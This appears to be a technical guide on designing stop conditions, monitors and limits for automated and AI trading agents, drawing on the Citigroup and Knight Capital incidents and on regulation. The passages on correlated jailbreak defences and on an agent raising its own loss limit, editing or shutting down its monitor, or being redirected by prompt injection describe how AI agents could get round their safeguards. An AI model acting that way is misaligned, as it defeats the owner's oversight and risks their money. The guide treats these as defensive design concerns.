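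The most widely used model assigns a fraction β of each part's failures to causes that disable every part at once. Suppose each layer silently breaks once in ten years on average, and the owner tests and repairs all of them once a year. With n identical layers, any of which can stop the system, the chance that none works when a fault occurs is about

[(1 − β) × 0.1]ⁿ / (n + 1) + β × 0.1 / 2

The first term covers separate failures, and the second covers the shared cause. (A single layer has a 5% chance of being broken, whatever β is.)

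| Layers | No shared causes | β = 10% | β = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33% | 0.77% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 0.025% | 0.52% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 0.002% | 0.50% | 1.5% |

With β at 10%, the fourth layer adds almost nothing. Rausand and Lundteigen give a range of 1% to 10% for industrial sensors, based on a safety standard's checklist. They note that the checklist's scores seem somewhat arbitrary. Rules that share one balance feed could easily have a higher β. The owner would gain more from a second balance source than from a fifth rule that uses the first source.

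The *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, which supervises UK banks and large brokers, describes a common-cause failure at Citigroup's London brokerage in 2021. In January, the business asked its engineers to switch off some checks in its order router because another system already performed them. A software bug also switched off the router's checks for duplicate orders, volume and price. In May, the router began sending about 600 orders a second for one stock, and it had generated more than a million by the time staff stopped it. The exchange discovered the problem, while the firm's monitoring staff noticed nothing because the disabled checks produced no alerts.

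Defences around AI models can fail together too. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In all fifteen pairs that could be measured, one defence was more likely to fail when the other did, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.75. If two defences each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, 1% of attacks get past both. Correlations in that range raise the figure to between 3.7% and 7.8%.

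Most of the correlation disappeared when the researchers compared attacks of similar difficulty, so the defences may fail together simply because some attacks are hard for all of them to stop. This should not reassure an owner much, since attackers can choose the hard attacks.

### When layers should vote

Instead of letting any layer stop the system, the owner can require two out of three to agree. This greatly reduces false trips if the three measure the same thing and rarely go wrong together. Suppose three balance feeds each report a large loss by mistake twice a year, each error takes a day to fix, and 10% of errors affect all three feeds. If any feed can stop the account, there are at most six false trips a year. With voting, Ye's formula gives

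6 × (0.9 × 2)² / 365 + 0.1 × 2 ≈ 0.25 a year

Most of the remaining false trips come from the shared errors, which voting cannot remove. Voting also misses more real faults, because two feeds have to be working for it to trip. With the failure rates from the previous table and β at 10%, the chance of a miss rises from 0.52% to about 1.3%, still well below the 5% for a single feed. The shared fraction may differ between false trips and missed trips. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* points out that a cause of missed trips need not cause false ones.

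Requiring at least two of the example account's four rules to trip before a stop would work badly, because the rules detect different failures. With the runaway program from the earlier example, waiting for the drawdown cap to trip as well as the daily limit would raise the loss from 3,000 to 15,000 dollars. A broken tool might trip only the failure counter, in which case the stop would never happen.

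Having several language models vote on an agent's work may also add less protection than expected. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* cites measurements showing that models from different companies make correlated errors.

### One quantity over several windows

The same quantity can need both a fast rule and a slow one. Google's reliability engineers use a method for this called burn-rate alerts, described in Google's *Alerting on SLOs*. They start with a target, such as 99.9% successful requests over 30 days, which leaves an error budget of 0.1%. The burn rate is the current error rate divided by that budget. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days, and at 10 it lasts three. The share of the budget used in a window is

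burn rate × window in hours / 720

Google recommends these starting values:

| Long window | Short window | Burn rate | Budget used | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 2% | Call an engineer now |
| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 5% | Call an engineer now |
| 24 hours | 2 hours | 3 | 10% | Next working day |
| 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 10% | Next working day |

An alert fires only when the burn rate exceeds the threshold in both windows. The long window filters out brief errors, and the short one ends the alert soon after the problem stops. In a total outage the burn rate is 1,000, so the one-hour rule fires in about 52 seconds.

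Google advises against a simpler rule that trips only after errors have stayed high for a fixed time. In its example, a service fails completely for five minutes out of every ten, so a rule that requires ten minutes of continuous errors never trips. A consecutive-failure counter has the same weakness.

The method also works well for spending. If an agent has a budget of 3,000 dollars a month, the first rule trips at 60 dollars in an hour, the second at 150 dollars in six hours and the last at 300 dollars in three days. In Churchill's accounting case, where the agent spent about 50,000 dollars in an hour, the one-hour rule would have tripped within about five seconds. The three-day rule would trip on steady spending of 110 dollars a day, which would otherwise use up the budget a few days early.

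Google's numbers fit less well when failures are common. With a 90% target, even a total outage gives a burn rate of only 10, so the one-hour rule can never trip. Suppose the agent that normally fails 5% of its tasks has this target, and a fault raises its failure rate to 15%. The burn rate rises from 0.5 to 1.5, and only the three-day rule trips, after about 36 hours. At 200 tasks an hour, the agent runs 7,200 tasks before that rule trips, compared with about 75 for the CUSUM in the section on performance floors.

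Low traffic can make alerts too sensitive. If a service with a 99.9% success target receives ten requests an hour, a single failure uses 13.9% of the monthly error budget and triggers an immediate alert. Google suggests combining related services, generating artificial requests or choosing a looser target. Artificial requests can hide a fault that affects only real users.

### From a warning to a shutdown

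Google's two responses show that a trip need not stop everything. An owner can choose among at least six actions:

| Action | What the system may still do | Possible trigger in the example account |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | Everything | 60-day average below its minimum |
| Slow down | Trade less often or in smaller sizes | 10% drawdown |
| Reduce only | Send orders that shrink a position | 2% loss since the previous close |
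| Pause | Cancel waiting orders | 3.2% loss since the previous close, or a price that is too old |
| Flatten | Close its positions | 15% drawdown |
| Shut down | Nothing | Orders that the agent's records cannot explain |

Five failed calls in a row need only a pause for the tool concerned, unless the agent cannot trade safely without it.

Milder actions can have tighter thresholds because their false trips cost less. The example account, when healthy, falls 2% below its previous close at some point on about ten days a year. Flattening it would cost about 400 dollars each time at the trading rate used earlier, or 4,000 dollars a year, whereas blocking new purchases for an afternoon costs little. But a paused account keeps its positions and can keep losing money, so it still needs the drawdown cap.

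A reduce-only rule has to check the position that would remain after the new order and any waiting orders are filled. If the account holds 30,000 dollars of a stock and no orders are waiting, a sale of 10,000 reduces the position. A sale of 70,000 would leave a 40,000 dollar bet on a falling price, which is larger than the original position, so the software should reject the order or cut it to 30,000.

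The derivatives exchange Eurex offers three of these actions. According to Eurex's *Pre trade risk measures*, breaching a trading firm's first limit triggers an alert, breaching the second imposes a minimum delay between the firm's orders, and breaching the third halts its trading. The delay doesn't apply to deletions, so the firm can still cancel orders quickly. Eurex Clearing's *Advanced Risk Protection Functional Reference Guide* describes a setting that determines whether the third level also deletes the firm's waiting orders.

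When two layers call for different actions, the system should usually take the more restrictive one. Eurex applies this principle when a trading firm and the clearing member that guarantees its trades both set limits. An agent should therefore stay paused if the daily loss limit requires it, even if every other layer allows trading.

The exception is when flattening conflicts with a rule about bad data. If prices have stopped updating, the calculated drawdown is unreliable, and closing orders could go out at badly wrong prices. The stale-price rule should take priority until a second source confirms the prices. The owner bears the risk of the open positions during this pause, so the system should also send an urgent alert. A program that has shut down can't cancel its orders or close its positions, so it should do both before shutting down if its data and its connection to the broker are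 sound.

### The Citigroup basket of May 2022

Citigroup's London brokerage had many of these layers on 2 May 2022, when a trader meant to sell 58 million dollars of European shares. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the UK's conduct regulator, explains that the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for dollars. One unit was worth about 7,684 dollars, so the system created a basket of 349 stock orders worth 444 billion dollars. The layers then reduced it as follows:

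| Stage | Orders remaining | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| After hard blocks in the order-entry system | 291 | $196 billion |
| After checks on entry to the trading system | 284 | $189 billion |
| After suspensions during trading | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The first two sets of checks blocked $255 billion. A trading algorithm then began selling the rest in small pieces, on a schedule meant to last all day. Four other controls suspended 242 orders during the selling. The trader cancelled everything about 14 minutes after the selling began. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount, and it lost $48 million. The algorithm's slow schedule limited the damage by giving the trader time to notice.

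The soft limits had no effect on the basket. The order-entry system listed 711 warnings in one window, which showed only 18 at a time. According to the PRA, 65 of the 711 were hard blocks, and the trader dismissed all the others with one click on "Override soft warnings". A final window correctly showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

One missing price feed weakened two of the defences. The trader checked the basket's size in a field that multiplied the number of units by the index price. Without the feed, the software used a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, close to what the trader expected. The soft limit on the basket's total value needed the same data. Its warning, at the bottom of the list, showed only that the value could not be found. A safer design would treat a limit as tripped when it can't be calculated.

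Traders had also learned to expect the warnings. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader on the same desk told the firm that the window appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. Earlier that year, the firm's auditors had found that nobody was monitoring whether such overrides were appropriate. Linklaters' *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design* suggests that the window may have trained traders to dismiss it. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) gives a similar example from hospitals, where clinicians miss critical cases because they have heard too many alarms. Warnings therefore need their own false-trip budget, even though dismissing one takes only a click.

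The human monitors did not stop the sale either. The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and the team sent its first email 20 minutes after the cancellation. The trader found the error in a separate risk system. It showed a rapidly growing $800 million short position in European shares, when the trader expected a long position of about $1 billion.

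A hard limit on the value of the whole basket would have stopped the order before any shares were sold. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, and by 2022 it was set at 4 billion dollars. That is about 69 times the intended trade, so it would rarely have blocked a normal order. London had only a hard limit of 2 billion dollars on each stock and another on the number of shares. The basket averaged about 1.3 billion dollars per stock, below the first limit.

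Another control suspended trading in a stock after its price moved by a set percentage. Staff had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since. At 15%, the control suspended only eight orders.

Within two weeks of the error, the firm lowered this threshold back to 5%, added the $4 billion basket limit in London and cut the limit per stock to $250 million. The lower limit per stock would not have been enough alone, because 349 orders of just under $250 million add up to about $87 billion.

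## Where the checks run and who can change them

A stop condition protects an account only if it keeps working when the fault it guards against occurs. Whether it does depends on where the check runs, which data it reads and who can change its threshold.

### Four places for a stop

An owner can put a stop condition in the agent's instructions, in the agent's own program, in a separate process, or at an outside company such as a broker, an exchange, a payment firm or a model provider.

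| Place | How quickly it can act | What disables it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's instructions | At the model's next decision | A model that misreads or ignores the instruction |
| Agent's own program | Before each action, almost instantly | A crash, a hang, or a restart that clears the count |
| Separate process | Before each action if orders pass through it, otherwise at its next check | Its own crash, stale data, or a route around it |
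| Outside company | Before an order or payment takes effect, or when its totals update | An outage, a loose setting, or activity at another company |

Instructions are the weakest of these. Models don't follow them reliably, as Barton and colleagues' logs showed, and software that shortens a long history can delete an instruction.

A check in the agent's own program is fast and needs few resources, but it often fails along with the program. If the program keeps the day's loss only in memory, restarting after a crash resets the count to zero. The program could then crash five times, losing 2,500 dollars each time, without tripping a 3,000-dollar limit, for a total loss of 12,500 dollars. Two copies of the program running by mistake can lose 3,000 dollars each, because each counts only its own losses. Reading the morning's balance and the current balance from the broker avoids both errors.

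A separate process can be a gateway or a monitor. A gateway receives every order and forwards only those that pass its checks. A monitor reads the account's results and cancels orders or halts trading afterwards. If a monitor checks the balance every ten seconds, the runaway program that loses 1,000 dollars a minute can lose about 170 dollars more than its limit before the next check.

The separate process needs its own data and its own credentials (the passwords or keys that the broker accepts). If a monitor takes the balance from the trading program, an error in that figure affects both. If the agent also holds a key that works directly with the broker, a bug can make it send orders that bypass the gateway. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten trading firms and found that many ran their checks on an internal server, which stopped orders that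 breached a limit from leaving the firm.

A limit at an outside company keeps working even if all the owner's machines fail, but it covers only the activity that goes through that company. An owner with accounts at two brokers, each with a 3,000-dollar limit, can lose 6,000 dollars. The company's totals can also arrive late. The accounting agent in Churchill's case ran up its whole bill in under an hour, so a spending cap based on hourly totals might not have tripped until all the money was spent.

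Different faults disable the checks in each place, so an owner can run checks in several places at once and set the loosest limit in the outermost one. The example account could have its 3% daily limit in a separate process and a 5% limit at the broker. Under the normal model, the 5% limit would trip falsely less than once in a thousand years. Real markets have more extreme days than the model predicts, so false trips would be more frequent but still rare.

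### Heartbeats and missing data

A separate monitor can crash too, and trading may then continue unmonitored. The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running.

A stop condition is safest when permission to trade expires unless the monitor keeps renewing it. Suppose the monitor sends the gateway a message every five seconds, and the gateway refuses new orders after three missed messages in a row. If the monitor crashes, trading pauses within about 15 seconds, during which the runaway program loses 250 dollars.

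The number of missed messages matters a great deal for false trips. If the network loses one message in a thousand at random, the formula for consecutive failures gives these averages for a system that runs around the clock:

| Missed messages before a trip | Average time between false trips |
|---|---|
| 1 | 83 minutes |
| 2 | 58 days |
| 3 | about 160 years |

Real networks lose messages in clusters, so the last figure is far too optimistic. Any outage longer than 15 seconds will pause trading, and the owner can estimate the true rate from the network's outage record.

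A heartbeat proves only that the code sending it is running. A monitor can send heartbeats on time while its price feed is frozen, so each heartbeat should include the times of the newest price and balance. Those times should come from the original source, because a program that stamps old data on arrival makes it look new. A regular signal from the feed itself is a better test for stale data than whether the price has changed, since a rarely traded share can go an hour without a trade.

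A missing or stale measurement should count as a trip, because the owner no longer knows whether the account has crossed its limit. Software often does the opposite by accident. Many programming languages represent a missing result as "not a number", and testing whether that value is larger or smaller than another always gives "false". A system with the rule "halt if the loss is above 3,000" therefore keeps trading when the loss is missing. Wording the rule as "trade only if the loss is below 3,000" makes the system halt instead.

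Even data that passes the test can be slightly old, which adds to the loss:

extra loss ≤ rate of loss × (allowed age of data + time between checks + time to act)

The runaway program can lose 750 dollars beyond its limit if the balance can be 30 seconds old, the monitor checks every 10 seconds, and cancelling orders takes 5 seconds.

A second source of data reduces unnecessary pauses. FINRA's 2026 report on brokers describes firms that can use another reference price, such as the last sale or the previous day's close, when the best current quote is missing. This works for checking whether an order's price is reasonable but works badly for a daily loss limit, because the previous day's close doesn't show today's loss.

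Fresh data can also be wrong. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the brokerage used test data in a weekend recovery test in October 2011. On Monday morning one of its trading desks was still producing automatic price quotes from that data, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight could not test whether its systems were relying on stale data. It responded with narrow fixes to that system, and a different system failed ten months later.

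### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its automatic router, SMARS, split each customer order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. In 2003 Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when a customer's order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg.

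In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation. The new code reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg.

The first signs came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began emailing staff. It sent 97 emails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. Nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30.

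The old code then processed 212 customer orders. Without a working counter, it kept sending child orders long after the customers' orders were complete. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and short positions of about $3.15 billion in other stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million.

Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well. Knight had no procedures for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

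Knight had measured the problem in several places, but none of the measurements stopped the orders:

| What Knight had | Why the orders continued |
|---|---|
| A record that the customers' orders were complete | The record did not reach the router |
| A 2-million-dollar limit on the account receiving the trades | Knight had not linked it to automatic controls |
| A position monitor, PMON | It had no link to order entry and depended on people watching it |
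| A cap on how far an order's price could be from the market | It did not cover orders received before the open |

Senior staff saw a large position building up on PMON when the market opened. The monitor did not display the account's limit, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind during heavy trading. Even with a perfect display, a person could not have reacted in time to keep the account within its limit. If the position grew at a steady rate, it increased by about 2.5 million dollars a second and passed the 2-million-dollar limit within the first second. By the end it was more than 3,000 times the limit.

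Enforcing a limit requires measuring the quantity, comparing it with the threshold and blocking the action. At Knight, software did the measuring and people had to do the rest. For certain strategies of one trading group, however, the firm's systems did all three, shutting down trading when losses exceeded a limit.

Knight had controls in the systems that handled orders before they reached the router, but those systems received only 212 ordinary orders. The fault was in the router, which turned them into millions. A check therefore has to run after the last component that can create or multiply orders. Comparing the shares leaving the router with the shares ordered would have exposed the fault almost at once.

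Knight agreed to pay a 12-million-dollar penalty. According to the SEC, it was the agency's first enforcement action under its market access rule.

### What the law requires

The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers that trade directly on US exchanges or give customers access to them. The rule, as given in Nasdaq's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, requires controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital thresholds, orders with unreasonable prices or sizes, and apparent duplicates. The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the financial controls. It must also review all its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

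Under the SEC staff guidance in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), checks before a trade must be automatic if any electronic system is involved in carrying it out. The guidance lets a broker use an exchange's tools only if the broker keeps control of them. It allows only the broker providing access to adjust a customer's credit limit during the day.

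The financial controls are meant to limit the broker's exposure and don't guarantee that a customer's losses stay small. An agent that trades only with money already in the customer's account can lose all of that money without threatening the broker's capital. The owner of the example account still needs a 3% limit, even if the broker fully complies with the rule.

European rules for firms that use trading algorithms are more specific about the mechanism. European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, requires among other things:

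- **A kill function** that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unfilled orders on every exchange.
- **Checks before each order** on its price, value and volume, and a limit on the number of messages sent.
- **A throttle on repetition**, which disables the system after a set number of repeated executions until a designated member of staff re-enables it.
- **Real-time monitoring** by both the responsible trader and an independent risk function, with alerts within five seconds.
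- **Comparison of records**, in which the firm checks its own logs against those of exchanges and brokers, in real time where they supply the data in real time.

Knight's case shows why the regulation requires both alerts and automatic blocks. Knight's position grew by an average of about 12 million dollars every five seconds. The router was making about 1,500 trades a second, so a throttle set at 10,000 repeated trades would have tripped after about seven seconds, without anyone having to read an alert.

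A kill function corresponds to a pause in the earlier list of actions. It cancels orders but doesn't close positions, so the firm still needs a plan for the positions it holds. *General Organisational Requirements*, the regulation's first chapter, requires compliance staff either to have access to the kill function themselves or to be in contact at all times with the people who can use it.

Exchanges have to provide another layer of checks. The rules for trading venues reproduced by Better Regulation require exchanges to limit how many orders each member sends per second. Exchanges must also be able to suspend a member's access and cancel its unfilled orders.

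### What supervisors say about limits and AI

ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, gives non-binding guidance on who can change or bypass trading limits in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The briefing followed a review of firms' checks prompted by a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic countries. Under the guidance, a limit that a trader or trading desk can override doesn't count as a hard block. Firms should involve their risk and compliance departments when changing a hard limit, and traders shouldn't be able to get around it by splitting a blocked order into smaller pieces.

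ESMA expects firms to check both the original order and the smaller orders made from it, including their running total. That would cover a fault like Knight's, in which each smaller order could look normal. Firms also shouldn't rely solely on an exchange's limits, because they remain responsible for their own limits.

The market access chapter of FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes similar problems at US brokers. Some firms let exchanges set their financial thresholds without the firm's involvement. Others lacked adequate procedures for changing limits during the day, such as requiring approval and making sure that temporary increases expire. The FCA's 2025 review found the checks themselves adequate at all ten firms, but at some it was unclear who was responsible for them.

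None of these regulators has written separate technical limits for AI trading agents. ESMA asks firms to consider the risks of trading signals from generative AI when they design their checks. It also warns that many small adjustments to a model can add up to a large, untested change. It notes that the EU's AI Act does not currently classify AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk.

In the United States, FINRA's *GenAI* warns that agents may exceed the authority a user intended to give them. It suggests that firms consider restricting agents' actions and tracking their decisions, but does not present these as new rules. FINRA's chief information officer told a Bloomberg conference on AI in finance that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*.

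The UK has taken a similar approach. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that regulated firms remain responsible for an AI system even if another company supplies it. Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has and which controls work in real time and under stress. The FCA also asked firms to consider whether to accept payments that an agent has instructed.

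*FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* (Chmiel, 2026) reports that at least ten brokers and software vendors connected agents to customers' live accounts in the first half of 2026. No regulator had written rules specifically for this practice, which left much of the design of the checks to the companies.

### What brokers offer, and who pays for mistakes

Brokers differ most in how much of a customer's money an agent can reach. Finder's comparison and Chmiel's report describe these arrangements:

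| Product | Where the agent trades | Other controls |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | Separately funded account | A notification for each trade, disconnection at any time |
| Coinbase for Agents | Separate sub-account | Capital limits, permitted assets, caps on trade size |
| eToro | Separately funded sub-account | A set budget |
| Public | Within Public's own platform | Customer approves each agent before it starts |
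| Webull | Customer's main account | – |

A separate account works as a total limit only if the agent can't borrow or move in more money. If the owner of the example account put 10,000 dollars in a separate account and kept 90,000 elsewhere, a runaway agent could lose at most 10,000 dollars. Robinhood's notifications only inform the customer, who then has to read the message and disconnect the agent. If that took ten minutes, the runaway program would lose 10,000 dollars in the meantime. After disconnection, the account still holds whatever the agent bought.

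Some products restrict the type of action as well as the amount. According to Chmiel, ThinkMarkets' agent can place trades but cannot touch client funds. A similar restriction would have blocked Lobstar Wilde's transfer, whatever its size.

If these controls fail, the customer usually bears the loss. Finder found that all five companies it reviewed place the risk of investment decisions on the customer. Robinhood states in its disclosures that it does not control, supervise or audit the agents that customers connect. Webull accepts no liability for losses from automated or AI-directed decisions. The US investor protection scheme, SIPC, covers up to $500,000 per customer when a brokerage fails and assets go missing, but not losses from an agent's bad trade at a solvent broker.

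Brokers may also have little financial reason to slow an agent down. Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, points out that a broker charging per transaction could benefit from an agent that trades day and night. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC for its position on agentic trading and investor protection. Finder knew of no public reply when it published its comparison.

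### Why an agent should not edit its own limits

Suppose the example account has lost 2,900 dollars today because its agent wrongly predicts that a share will soon recover. If the agent can change the daily limit, the same prediction gives it a reason to raise the limit from 3,000 to 6,000 dollars. The limit then depends on the judgement that caused the loss. The agent might raise it because it treats the limit as an obstacle to completing its task, without any aim of escaping control.

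An outsider could also exploit an agent's permission to raise its own limits. Agents read web pages, emails and other text that strangers can write, and in an attack called prompt injection, instructions hidden in that text may change what an agent does. If the agent has that permission, one successful attack can both disable the protection and cause the loss.

Even without a "change limit" tool, an agent that can run commands on the monitor's computer might edit the settings file or shut the monitor down. The owner should therefore store the limits and the broker's key where the agent's program has no access, preferably on another machine. The agent needs permission to submit orders to the gateway, but not to withdraw money, create keys or change the gateway's settings.

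An agent can safely be allowed to tighten a limit, since the worst result is usually an unnecessary pause. Only a person should be able to loosen one, and that person should see the account's figures directly from the monitor as well as the agent's explanation. A temporary increase in a limit should expire automatically, as FINRA recommends for brokers.

An owner who works alone has no risk department to approve changes and may be tempted to raise a limit during a losing day. A simple substitute for that approval is to apply lower limits immediately but higher ones only on the next trading day, so the owner can't loosen the current day's limit after a loss.

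## What happens after a stop

When a stop condition trips, it starts a series of actions, each of which can go wrong. A careless shutdown can sell the same shares twice, and a careless restart can repeat the payment an agent was making when it stopped.

### Shutting down a trading system

For a trading system, the safest sequence is usually:

1. Block new orders.
2. Cancel the waiting orders and wait for the broker to confirm each cancellation.
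3. Reconcile positions, which means comparing the program's own record with the broker's.
4. Hold, hedge or flatten what remains.

Blocking comes first because a program that is still running can replace orders as fast as the monitor cancels them. The second step includes a wait because an order can still fill before the cancellation request arrives. Suppose the account holds $30,000 of a stock and has an open order to sell all of it at a slightly higher price. If the system sends a second order to sell all of it without waiting, both may fill. The account then has an unintended $30,000 bet that the price will fall.

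Some waiting orders protect a position, such as an order at the broker to sell if the price drops 5%. Cancelling all orders removes that protection. If the owner plans to hold the position, these protective orders should stay in place. If the system is about to close the position, it should cancel them just before it sends the closing orders.

When the two records disagree, the broker's figure determines how much to close. The difference may be the fault that caused the trip, so the system should stay stopped until someone can explain it.

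### Holding, hedging or flattening

Flattening removes the risk of further price moves but can be expensive when there are few buyers. Suppose the example account holds $40,000 of a small company's shares, which have a volatility of 3% a day. Selling them all at once costs 5%, while selling a fifth on each of five days costs 1%. The owner can also hedge by betting against an index fund. If the shares' correlation with the index is 0.6, the best hedge still leaves √(1 − 0.6²) = 80% of the price risk.

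| Action | Expected cost ($) | Typical gain or loss from price moves ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Flatten at once | 2,000 | 0 |
| Sell over five days | 400 | 1,300 |
| Hedge, and sell over five days | 460 | 1,050 |
| Hold for the same time | 0, plus the later cost of selling | 2,400 |

Selling slowly is cheaper on average if the program is faulty and the share is behaving normally, but flattening may be worth 2,000 dollars if the share's price is collapsing because of bad news. An automatic rule can rarely distinguish these cases, so the owner should choose an action for each holding in advance.

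A stop can also interrupt a hedge halfway. Say a program plans to buy 50,000 dollars of one oil company's shares and bet the same amount against another's, so that its profit depends only on how the two perform relative to each other. If the stop trips between the two trades and the account keeps the shares, a 4% fall in oil shares costs it 2,000 dollars, even though the strategy was meant to have little exposure to oil.

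At a trading cost of 0.2%, selling the first company's shares immediately costs 100 dollars. Completing the pair costs 100 dollars now and 200 later to close both sides, so selling immediately is cheaper. Completing the pair becomes the better choice if the first company's shares are hard to sell. If trading them costs 5%, selling immediately would cost 2,500 dollars, while completing the pair would hedge the position as the system sells the shares slowly. A simple reduce-only rule would block the hedge because it opens a new position. To allow it, the rule would have to measure the account's overall exposure.

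### Agents with half-finished work

An agent can stop after taking an action but before recording it. Suppose an agent paying 40 invoices halts just after it sends the 17th payment. Its records show only 16 payments, so on restart it pays the 17th invoice again.

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, studies a version of this problem in which a service carries out a request, such as a payment, but its reply gets lost. The agent sees only a timeout, which looks the same whether or not the payment went through. If the agent retries, it may pay twice, and if it gives up, it may leave the bill unpaid. A more capable model can't reliably choose correctly, because it still lacks the information to tell the two cases apart.

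The service can either let the agent look up what happened or ignore repeated payments. For the service to recognize a repeat, the agent has to attach a unique identifier to each payment and save that identifier before sending the payment. The service then ignores any payment whose identifier it has already processed. If the agent creates a new identifier after restarting, the service treats the repeat as a new payment.

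Wang tested such remedies on three families of language models, varying only what the tools offered while keeping the task, model and failure the same. Tools designed for safe handling of side effects reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points. Checking the final result reduced false reports about a task's outcome by 27.8 points, though this benefit varied greatly between models. Saving the state of the work outside the program raised recovery by 100 points. That gain is less surprising because the test deliberately erased the program's memory, leaving the version without saved state nothing to recover from.

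Some half-finished work needs undoing. If an agent stops after booking a flight but before booking the hotel, someone has to complete the trip or cancel the flight. The software can save an undo action with each completed step, then run these actions in reverse order after a stop. A few steps, such as sending an email, cannot be undone, so the agent should leave them until last where it can. The stop should also allow refunds and cancellations. Otherwise, a spending limit could block the cancellation that would bring the money back.

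### Why a trip must survive a restart

Many servers run a supervising program that restarts any software that exits. If a stop condition shuts down the trading program but keeps the trip only in memory, the supervisor undoes the stop within seconds. The restarted program may also forget the high-water mark and begin a new one at the account's current value. Three such restarts would let an account with a 15% cap fall to

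100,000 × 0.85⁴ ≈ 52,200 dollars

before the cap tripped for the fourth time.

The system should save the trip to disk or a database, along with its cause, the high-water mark and any unfinished orders. It should do this before cancelling or selling anything, so that if it crashes partway through, it stays stopped and can resume the shutdown. If that record is missing or unreadable at startup, the program should start in the stopped state. Lobstar Wilde's creator says the agent made its mistaken transfer after restarting with only part of its memory.

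### The cap that never clears

A drawdown cap that sells everything in an account can prevent the recovery required to resume trading. The account in the section on drawdown caps rose to 120,000 dollars and tripped its cap at a floor of 102,000. It then holds only cash, so its drawdown stays at about 15%. If the rule allows trading again only at a new high, the account can't trade to recover the loss. Even with 4% annual interest on the cash, reaching 120,000 dollars would take just over four years.

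Letting trading resume as soon as the drawdown falls below 15% is no better, because a little interest earned on the account could restart trading and the first small loss would stop it again.

One solution is to reduce positions without closing them all. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates AI-managed portfolios in which some accounts halve their risky holdings at a 15% drawdown and restore them once the drawdown has shrunk to 7.5%. That recovery requires a gain of 8.8%, which takes about 13 months on average for a healthy example account earning 8% a year at half size.

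An owner who does close all positions needs another way to resume trading. The table gives the cost of five re-entry rules for the example account. The account misses a gain of about 0.063% for each day it stays out of the market while healthy.

| Re-entry rule | What the owner learns first | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| New baseline at once | Nothing | A further 15% loss |
| Ten-day wait | Whether a brief disturbance has passed | 0.6% in missed gains |
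| 60 days at quarter size | 60 days of real results | 2.9% in missed gains, or a loss of about 1% if the account is failing |
| 60 days of simulated trading | 60 days of approximate results | 3.8% in missed gains |
| Human approval | The cause, if the person finds it | Missed gains until the review, and mistaken approvals |

All five eventually need a new baseline, because the drawdown measured from the old high-water mark would trip the cap again. A waiting period helps with an outage or a panic that ends on its own, but not with a strategy that has lost its edge, which is the fault a drawdown cap detects best.

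A day of trading at a reduced size provides as much evidence as a day at full size, because the Sharpe ratio doesn't depend on the size of the positions. But sixty days is a short record, and a healthy account has a 31% chance of ending it with a loss.

Simulated trading risks no money, but it can't reveal a fault in how the system sends real orders. It may also ignore slippage, as the simulation in Barton and colleagues' second fleet did. Kaminski and Lo's re-entry threshold similarly avoids the deadlock by following the strategy's returns while the investor is out of the market.

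Human approval is the only one of the five restart rules that can lead to a repair. It works best when the person has to name the cause and the fix, because people may click a bare "resume" button without thinking, as with Citigroup's warning window. The rule should also match the layer that triggered the stop. After a data feed fails, the system can use the half-open breaker's trial call, while a 15% drawdown justifies a person's review followed by a period of trading at reduced size.

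### How automatic resets add up

A cap with an automatic new baseline limits each fall but not the total. If each cycle ends in a loss of a fraction c, the loss after n cycles is

total loss = 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

The next table compares a constant 15% cap with one that halves after every trip. It ignores overshoot and assumes the account never makes a new high between trips.

| Trips | Total loss, 15% cap each time | Total loss, cap halves each time |
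|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 27.8% | 21.4% |
| 3 | 38.6% | 24.3% |
| 5 | 55.6% | 26.4% |
| 10 | 80.3% | 27.1% |

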